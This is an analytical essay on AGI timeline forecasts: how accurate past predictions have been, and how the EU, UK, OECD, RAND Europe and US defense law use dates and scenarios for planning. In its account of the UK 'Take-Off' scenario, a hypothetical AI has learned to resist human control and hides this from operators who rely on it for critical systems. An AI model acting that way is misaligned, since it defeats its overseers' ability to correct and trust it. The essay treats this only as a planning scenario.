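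Testing the condition requires internal company data on how much research output has grown and how much sooner each doubling in software efficiency now arrives. If output doubled and the time per doubling fell by a quarter, d would be 1.5. Evaluators with METR's level of access could calculate this and publish only the ratio of g to d, which would help competitors much less than the underlying data would.

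Without such access, outsiders can track how fast test scores rise through 2027, preferably across all developers and on tests that the best models haven't saturated. A one-time gain from AI assistance would leave progress at about twice the old rate, while a strengthening feedback loop should push it to three or four times the old rate, unless companies adopt the proposed waits between model generations. The evidence will be most informative when growth in compute slows. If AI progress still accelerates then, it will be hard to argue that chips were the limit.

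## How accurate AI forecasts have been

Erdil and Kokotajlo had the same public evidence about AI research, yet Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 20% at most, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. When the same evidence allows such different forecasts, readers have to decide whose judgment to trust, and the obvious way to do that is to check past forecasts. Some of the earliest forecasters expected far too much of AI, while most forecasters in the past two years have expected too little.

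### Twenty years away

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that, like Simon's, they most often put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from laypeople's or from old predictions that had already failed.

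Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that study's finding about experts and laypeople to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a recheck of the same data, shows that people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. Simon may therefore have been typical of those who predicted in public but not of the field. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions by then, and most of those surveyed didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. The recheck also found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait (r = −0.017), which counts against the theory that they pick dates they hope to live to see.

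The 15-to-25-year pattern is harder to dismiss. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that predictions made before and after 2000 are fairly similar, which suggests that forecasters weren't learning much. Forecasts from today's large samples fall in the same range. AI researchers put HLMI about 17 years away, and the LEAP panel's dates for AGI are 21 and 24 years away.

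Researchers have not always said that AGI is twenty years away. In AI Impacts' surveys, the predicted wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 17 in December 2024, and the passing of time accounts for only about eight of those 28 years.

### Milestones that researchers tried to date

AI Impacts also asks researchers to predict when AI will reach narrower milestones, many of which have since been reached. Alexander (2023) graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, two years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. The 2016 group did well. They predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right.

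The 2022 survey group answered the same questions, and their forecasts were very inaccurate. AI reached nine milestones earlier than they expected and none later. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance that AI would succeed so soon. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would not reach a certain standard of poker until 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

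Alexander suspects that respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable and then work out the year. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have stayed the same if researchers had stuck to their dates and moved six years if they had always given the same wait. In both surveys, respondents expected tasks of medium difficulty to be five to ten years away, which happened to be about right in 2016 but was badly wrong in 2022, so one accurate set of forecasts is weak evidence of skill.

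The researchers also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2. This is a serious weakness in a forecast of HLMI, which can't arrive until AI can do every task.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

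The time-horizon figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the rest come from Todd. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, made the first two forecasts.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
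| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most panelists) | 4% | 5.7% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (LEAP medians) | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours in May |
| AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

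Forecasters can go wrong by assuming that a recent speed-up will end at once, as the panel in effect did when it forecast time horizons. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.5 hours and the experts' was 3.4. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every 210 days, which was the historical rate before the trend sped up. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours, and Todd had predicted 6.

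Todd made a milder version of the same mistake elsewhere, often setting forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Another mistake was to treat equal point gains on a test as equal progress. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years, but a forecaster who assumes it gains two points every six months would expect 10%.

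The largest forecasting error was in mathematics, where AI did in 21 months what the median researcher had expected to take almost thirty years. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy."

Other forecasters did better over part of this period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. That forecast was also higher than Todd's 32% for a year later, so much of the panel's error on FrontierMath was avoidable. Survey respondents were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, expecting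 88% when the best score was 81%.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, studied an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd adds that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. A record of underestimating benchmark progress while getting the wider economy about right fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view at least as well as it fits a forecast of AGI by 2030.

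### How *AI 2027* has done

The AI Futures Project has twice graded the pace of events against its own scenario, AI 2027. A pace of 100% means that events are on the scenario's schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace at about 65%, and in August the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

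AI 2027 underestimated some developments and overestimated others. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning about $65 billion. It expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the AI Futures Project now thinks the real lead was two months at most.

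The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring chips a high priority, which the AI Futures Project says probably hasn't happened. The leading American company in the chapter can protect itself from criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but the project says this isn't true of OpenAI or Anthropic. The project considers its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error, though it also doubts the survey it used to measure that attention. AI's help with research is also behind the forecast, partly because the project has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

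The two grades cover different predictions, so the rise from 65% to 70–90% may not reflect an acceleration. The second grade drops the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which was badly wrong. The result also depends on the method of averaging. In the first round, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%.

A bigger limitation is that the controversial part of the scenario can't be checked yet. Many skeptics could have accepted its account of 2025 and 2026, in which coding agents improve and revenue grows rapidly. They disagree with its account of 2027, in which AI automates coding and then research, and superintelligence follows within the year.

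In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a series of forecasts, the main one being AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* leaves that forecast open. It marks him wrong for expecting secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only about three to six months behind.

### Dates that company leaders missed

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions and has two AI models check the verdicts. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true: Eliezer Yudkowsky's, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses belong to company leaders:

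- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The fourth is Hinton's forecast about radiologists. The site graded it by the number of radiologists in the United States, which grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Hinton also predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists do, which that count doesn't measure.

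None of the leaders' forecasts on that list came true on time, yet Todd found the leaders only slightly too optimistic. Both findings can be right, because yes-or-no grading treats a forecast that came true six months late the same as one that was wrong by decades. The sample is also tiny, and the site lists the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably not the most careful ones.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how likely the events seemed beforehand. A forecaster could score 95% just by predicting that next year will resemble this one. Stating a probability with each forecast avoids this problem, but company leaders rarely do so.

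### Forecasts that moved in both directions

A forecaster who has used all the available evidence should be as likely to move a median forecast to a later date as to an earlier one. If the next revision were predictable, the forecaster should already have made it. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster is reacting slowly to evidence, and big swings back and forth suggest that the forecaster is overreacting.

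Metaculus forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved in both directions. According to Alexander, the date on its question about "weakly general" AI began at 2055 and dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Over the next year or so, forecasters moved it about 15 years later, for "approximately no reason" in Alexander's view. It fell sharply again in April 2022, after a Google paper that mostly confirmed what people already believed about larger models, then barely moved after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2025, the date on the site's main AGI question has moved two years later and then more than two years earlier.

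Alexander also cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The site's forecasts were more accurate than a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but their advantage was about 30% smaller on the 56 AI questions than on questions in general. Users may be worse at forecasting AI, or the AI questions may be harder.

Unlike most forecasters, the AI Futures Project has published a history of its authors' medians. The last two rows use its later updates.

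| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Around the end of 2027 |

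Kokotajlo's 20-year jump in 2020 is partly an artifact of comparing different kinds of estimates. The first two dates are guesses based on the chance he gave for 2040, and the third was for a "point of no return," which could come before AGI. Over the next six years, as ChatGPT and several generations of models came out, his median stayed within a range of about four years. In 2025 it moved later, when progress seemed slower than in the scenario, and in 2026 it moved earlier, when coding agents improved faster than he had expected.

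Lifland's revisions look more like a slow reaction. In 2021 Lifland assumed that people who work on AI safety were biased toward early dates, and set a median of 2060. The next five revisions all moved the median earlier, and by April 2025 it was 2031. Lifland attributes the mid-2024 revision at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner.

### From test scores to a date for AGI

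The best forecasters earned their reputations on events that were months away. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The LEAP superforecasters' date for AGI is roughly 20 years away, about 25 times as long as that 300-day horizon. 80,000 Hours warns that skill at predicting current events may not carry over to distant, unprecedented events.

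The recent error justifies shortening the long forecasts only if forecasters made them by extending a trend. In that case, if superforecasters assumed that time horizons double every 210 days and the true figure is four months, their 21-year wait shrinks to about 12 years, which moves their median from 2047 to around 2038. But they may have chosen 2047 mostly to allow for obstacles such as unreliable agents or a shortage of chips, and a faster time-horizon trend is little evidence of how long those will last.

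No forecast of AGI has yet come true. Some have failed, including Simon's and Musk's, but the median dates in current forecasts are still in the future. In the first few years, AGI's arrival would be stronger evidence for early forecasts than its absence would be against them. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and another gives 10%. AGI arriving by then would favor the first forecaster by five to one, while its absence would favor the second by only 1.8 to one (0.9/0.5). Its absence would therefore be a poor reason to dismiss everyone who expected AGI early.

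AI forecasters might eventually provide a better test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how quickly their accuracy falls on other kinds of questions. About a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions. Their advantage is that developers can rerun them on old questions with only the data available at the time. With a model trained only on text from before 2010, researchers could grade thousands of ten-year forecasts in an afternoon. Making such a model good enough would be difficult, since there is much less old text to train it on.

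### Copying, money and influence

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and now roughly agree. Evidence explains some of this convergence, but forecasters also learn from one another's conclusions. In April the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to company researchers' repeated claims that automated research was coming soon. One commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning for uncertain dates, usually states probabilities close to those they would hold without deferring to others, to avoid "deference cascades." In such a cascade, each person moves toward the group's view, and the group then looks more certain than its evidence justifies.

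Copying makes a crowd less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them reduces error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI dates, but many of the people who publish them know each other and read the same few charts.

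Company leaders have money at stake, but their recent record suggests that this distorts their short-range forecasts less than critics assume. They see unreleased models and help decide when to release them, which helps them predict the next year or so but doesn't help much with a date ten years away. It makes sense to give more weight to their forecasts of next year's products than to their forecasts of AGI, and to add some months even to the product forecasts. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research gave about a 6% chance, will be one of the next that can be checked.

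Forecasts can also change what they predict. An early date might lead investors to fund more data centers, which would bring AGI closer, or lead governments to slow development, which would delay it. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in an interview about an AI arms race with China. His apparent reference is weak evidence that either effect has occurred.

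The chance that a forecast will prompt a slowdown makes it harder to score, because a warning that worked would later look like a false alarm. The AI Futures Project avoids this by forecasting only what happens if nobody slows AI down. But if governments do slow it down, nobody will be able to tell whether the project's dates were right.

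## How governments have used the forecasts

Governments have used AI forecasts in two main ways. Some politicians have cited a date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence and based their arguments on it. Officials more often write several possible futures, called scenarios, and check whether a plan would work in each. Plans based on a single date fail if that date is wrong. Testing plans against scenarios avoids that risk, but it rarely leaves visible evidence, so it is hard to tell whether it has changed any decisions.

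### A date in a budget speech

The best-known official use of a forecast date comes from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. On 20 May 2025 she told a conference that when the current EU budget was drawn up, officials did not expect AI to approach human reasoning until around 2050. She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

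She was arguing for a more flexible budget. EU budgets run for seven years, and the current one committed 90% of its money in advance and left less than 4% for flexible use. She listed AI, along with storms and floods, among the things that planners in 2019 and 2020 could not foresee. If expectations can move by 24 years within the life of one budget, it makes sense to keep more money in reserve, whether or not the new date is right. A shift that large is also a reason not to put much trust in the new date.

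Von der Leyen had been more careful at a summit in Paris in February, when she said only that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. In May, she said "we" instead of "some."

After what critics called a lengthy process, the Commission disclosed that it had based the date on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to an open letter quoted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). The speech gave no source for the older date of 2050, but that date is similar to those in surveys of researchers. As of May 2025, the latest AI Impacts survey put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2047. The comparison is loose because HLMI is a much harder standard than "approaching" human reasoning. Even so, much of the 24-year shift may come from a change in whose forecasts the Commission used.

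MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published the 73 scientists' letter on 10 November 2025. The scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the claim and called the executives' statements marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof." The National (2025) reports that they also warned that she was close to enabling a speculative bubble and that relying on executives could weaken the Commission as a regulator. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures.

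The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. A spokesperson said in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* that responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios." This explanation is hard to reconcile with the words "we expect," though it fits the argument about the budget.

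The critics had a good case against the method, since three executives with money at stake are a poor sample of expert opinion and the Commission could easily have cited surveys as well. Their other objections were weaker. Nobody can formally prove a forecast, and company leaders have recently been among the better forecasters over a year or so. The date has also held up better than the letter implied it would. By the end of 2026, AI had refuted long-held beliefs in computer science and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it still couldn't do a video editor's job. Whether that counts as approaching human reasoning depends on the definition, which the speech didn't give.

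The date probably had little effect on spending, too. Two of the critics point out in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) that the Commission's AI Continent plan expects the next generation of models to bring a leap toward AGI. They count the EU's aim of tripling its data center capacity in five to seven years among the costs of such speculation. But tripling over that period means growth of only 17% to 25% a year, and Europe would need more data centers for ordinary AI anyway. A government that expected human-level AI within a year would probably build much faster.

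### Britain's five scenarios

In June 2026, the UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and civil servants, published *AI Scenarios 2030*, produced with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The report describes five versions of the year 2030, without choosing a date for artificial general intelligence or giving any scenario a probability. The scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can add their own policies and see what happens.

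The scenarios combine different outcomes for six "critical uncertainties," which are factors that matter a lot and are hard to predict:

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and at which tasks it matches people.
- **Distribution and access:** how many companies and countries have leading AI, and who can afford to use it.
- **Security:** whether AI stays under human control, and how well criminals and hostile states can exploit it.
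- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI, and how much they let it do alone.
- **Labor displacement:** whether AI mostly helps workers or replaces them.
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on standards or compete.

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each factor. The ends of the scale are the limits of what the office considers plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in 2026. A high score can mean a bad outcome, since a 5 for displacement means that AI is replacing large numbers of workers.

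| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(The scores are rough. An annex to the same document gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.)

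In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work and still needs people to step in occasionally. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download and modify have nearly caught up with the best private ones, and attackers use AI to automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. In Slow Burn, defenses generally keep up with attacks.

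In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, so unemployment stays stable and wages rise at a rate last seen in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, firms automate whole jobs, and only half of the people they replace find new work. The lost wages reduce consumer spending enough to cancel almost all the growth expected from AI.

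Take-Off begins when AI automates AI research. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The most advanced one has learned during training to resist human control, and it hides this from its operators, who have already put it in charge of critical systems.

The design is useful mainly because it gives two pairs of scenarios the same capability score. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, yet unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other. Even with a perfect forecast of what AI can do in 2030, a finance ministry wouldn't know how much to set aside for unemployment benefits.

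### Where AGI fits in

The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, because there is no agreed definition and because AI could transform society well before reaching it. Its own document defines AGI in two ways. The glossary defines it as human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks, a standard that AI meets by 2030 in three of the five scenarios. An annex defines it more strictly, as AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, and only the Take-Off scenario comes close to meeting that definition.

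The scenarios depend on a forecast of the trend, not on a date for AGI. The office describes the middle level of capability as a continuation of current progress. At that level, AI completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. According to the annex, the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and the introduction gives a 50% time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If the 80% time horizon was a quarter of that, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview, it was 3 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would then take 5.8 doublings, which would end in mid-2029 at seven months each, or in January 2028 at the more recent rate of four months.

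The scenario that is supposed to continue the current trend fits the older, slower trend better. This may be deliberate, because METR's tasks are mostly software and the scenario covers all remote work. The office warns that it isn't simply extending one measure. But an official who treats the middle scenarios as the default may be leaving too little time.

The two slow scenarios have aged faster. In both, AI in 2030 is still limited at producing new insights. The scenarios were supposed to last for four years, but within five months of publication a model had found the core of a new method for 3-SAT with no human input. That result comes from only one field, where work is unusually easy to check.

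### What changed since 2023

The Government Office for Science wrote its first set of scenarios quickly, for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is dated January 2024, but the public didn't see it until April 2025, after the first reasoning models had come out. The report considered five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team discarded those that made no sense, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote.

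For the new edition, the office rewrote all the evidence but kept most of the framework. It made labor displacement a separate factor, because the old version confused how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. The stories changed more:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI no longer clearly disappoints, because companies find new uses for existing models |
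| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, and the benefits of open models get more attention |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5, since mass job losses require most firms to use AI |
| AI on a Knife Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Security falls from 4 to 1, and loss of control becomes the central danger |
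| None | Augmented Growth | A new, mostly positive future |

The new score for Open Frontier shows how much expectations for AI have risen. A world of moderately capable AI, which was considered steady progress in 2023, is now considered a slowdown.

Adding Augmented Growth reverses a 2023 decision to leave out largely favorable futures so that every scenario would give policymakers problems to solve. Leaving them out made the scenarios harder tests, but it also meant that a department couldn't check whether its plans would let Britain benefit if things went well.

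### The work left to departments

Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six things the office asks departments to do with the scenarios. For each scenario, a team should ask how it would meet its objectives and plan what to measure so that it would notice that future approaching. It should test its current plan to find where it fails. It should also consider which future would be best for the UK, discuss how people elsewhere would see that future, and identify whether its own proposals make good or bad outcomes more likely.

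Teams can also try three suggested exercises. In "backcasting," a team chooses the 2030 it wants and works backward to the steps that would lead there. In "stress testing," it runs one policy through all five scenarios. The third adds a shock, such as a policy that fails or a trend that stops. For instance, officials expect the big technology companies to stay close to the leading edge of AI, so a team would work out what happens if they don't.

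The 2023 edition named three "low regret" measures that looked worthwhile in every scenario: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it, and working more closely with other countries. The key findings of the 2026 edition name no such measures and leave departments to find their own.

The Department of Health and Social Care provides the only detailed example of a department doing this work. It used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, and extended each further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from AI companies to check whether the scenarios were believable and ask what they would mean for patients and staff.

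The department left out both slow scenarios because it treated highly capable AI as a given. In its view, the questions for health care were how Britain would use that AI and who would profit from it. Excluding the slow scenarios saved effort, but it made the exercise depend on a forecast again. Suppose the department planned to train fewer administrators because AI would do their work by 2030. The plan might pass all three tests and still fail in Slow Burn, one of the excluded scenarios, where public opposition keeps AI out of some medical settings.

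### Four speeds from the OECD

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published a simpler set of scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies only the speed of AI progress.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help and frequent errors |
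| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Most or all cognitive tasks, at least as well as people |

AGI and superintelligence are variations on the fastest scenario. Other variations remove a single ability. "Forgetful AI," for example, is a version of the third scenario.

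The team drew on expert interviews, research papers and METR's seven-month doubling time. It gave no probabilities and concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four. The experts it consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. The team therefore advised governments only to consider the whole range.

The paper's evidence stops in October 2025. Its lowest scenario, in which AI stays at roughly that month's level until 2030, has already proved wrong as written, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about sixteenfold since that October. Progress could still stall, but at a much higher level than the OECD described.

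The lack of probabilities also limits how governments can use the paper. Suppose a safeguard costs €1 billion and would prevent €10 billion of damage, but only if progress accelerates. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of that scenario is above 10%. The OECD shows only that the scenario is possible, so a government can't tell from the paper whether to buy the safeguard.

According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenarios did contribute to another official document, the International AI Safety Report 2026. This review of the evidence, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in turn informs governments. The British office, for example, cites it on what current AI can do.

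These documents share contributors and data, so they are not independent opinions and their agreement is weak evidence. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, later advised the British office on its scenarios. Maksym Andriushchenko belonged to the safety report's writing team, which advised the OECD, and also co-wrote a study of Europe's readiness for AGI. The British and OECD documents both rely on METR's measurements.

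### A window for Europe

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a study of Europe's readiness by RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, concludes that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work.

To reach this window, Negele and colleagues looked at surveys, forecasting websites and quantitative models, then checked whether a shortage of chips, data or better algorithms would make such early dates implausible. They asked only whether AGI is likely enough, soon enough, for Europe to treat it as a serious planning scenario, and concluded that it is. They did not try to predict a specific year.

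They also found Europe unprepared. It hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power, its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, and its governments have little ability to follow what the best systems can do. Their main recommendation was that the Commission president order an "AGI Preparedness Report" on three subjects: gaining the economic benefits without becoming dependent on others, preparing institutions and society for fast change, and keeping international relations stable. They modelled the proposal on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. They wanted a lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing, who would work independently with a small team and finish within about six months. The European Council, where national leaders meet, would then discuss the report at a dedicated event.

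Recommending a report is a modest step that suits the evidence. The LEAP experts are among the more cautious groups, and their answers still imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. That chance justifies paying for six months of study, though it is a weak reason to reorganize an economy. The recommendation would still be sound if the forecast were far off.

The window also covers most of the next EU budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. This overlap supports von der Leyen's call for flexibility better than her own date did. Negele and colleagues quote her remark early in their report as a sign that senior politicians now expect AGI soon. That is a fair use of the remark, although it goes back to three company executives.

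### A committee in American defense law

US law requires the military to study the possible development of AGI, but does not adopt a date for its arrival. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study how AGI and other AI more advanced than any existing system might develop, and what rival countries are doing. It must also work out how the military should adopt and control such systems, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

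Congress therefore didn't have to decide whether AGI would come in 2028 or 2050. The committee's deadlines stay the same even if the forecasts change. Little is wasted if AGI turns out to be far away, but if it is close, a committee can study the problem for a year without changing how the military buys or uses anything.

### Evidence of changed decisions

There is little evidence that scenario exercises have changed government decisions. The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to test policies and that demand is steady. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in workshops for the second set. But the office doesn't name a policy that changed as a result, and its account of the health department's project describes better scenarios but no new plan. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and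 cabinet, has also run an exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank.

The exercises may still be useful. Departments rarely publish early drafts of their plans, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a plan improved after a test or was good from the start. A test can also be worthwhile if the plan passes and nothing changes. In the war games that Sarma and colleagues cite, assumptions about AGI affected what participants recommended, though they didn't have to pay for it.

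Better evidence would be easy to produce. A department could publish one plan as it stood before a stress test, the scenario in which the plan failed, and the change officials made as a result. The American committee could provide a similar test in its report, due in January, by stating which decisions should change and what would have to happen first.

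## How to plan when the date is uncertain

Scenarios can show where a plan would fail, but not what a government should do instead. Danzig (2011), in *Driving in the Dark*, made this point about the Pentagon, which by law writes a 20-year forecast of threats every four years. He argued that long-range predictions about security will usually be wrong, and that it is harder to predict when something will happen than what will happen. Europeans had discussed a possible great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices did not fall much in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. A few investors foresaw the collapse in American house prices but still struggled because they couldn't tell when it would come. A government could likewise be right to expect AGI but wrong about the date by fifteen years.

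Policymakers who don't know when AGI will come have four main options: they can prepare now in case it comes early, prepare in stages as agreed triggers are met, build general resilience that would help whenever it comes, or wait until the evidence is firm.

### The case for each rule

People who would prepare now argue that being late would do more harm than being early. Sarma and colleagues write that if AI transforms the economy in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If the transformation comes only in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have hired evaluators and built monitoring systems too soon, but it can use them in the meantime. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a 2025 roundtable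 in the US Capitol broadly agreed that uncertainty itself strengthens the case for early planning. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the event. Uncertainty does strengthen the case for cheap plans, but it also raises the chance of wasting money on expensive ones.

Preparing in stages avoids much of that waste. One way to do this is an "if-then commitment," in which a company or government names an AI capability and the safeguards that must be in place once a model has it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents this as a way to contain a risk without requiring costly safeguards for models that don't pose it.

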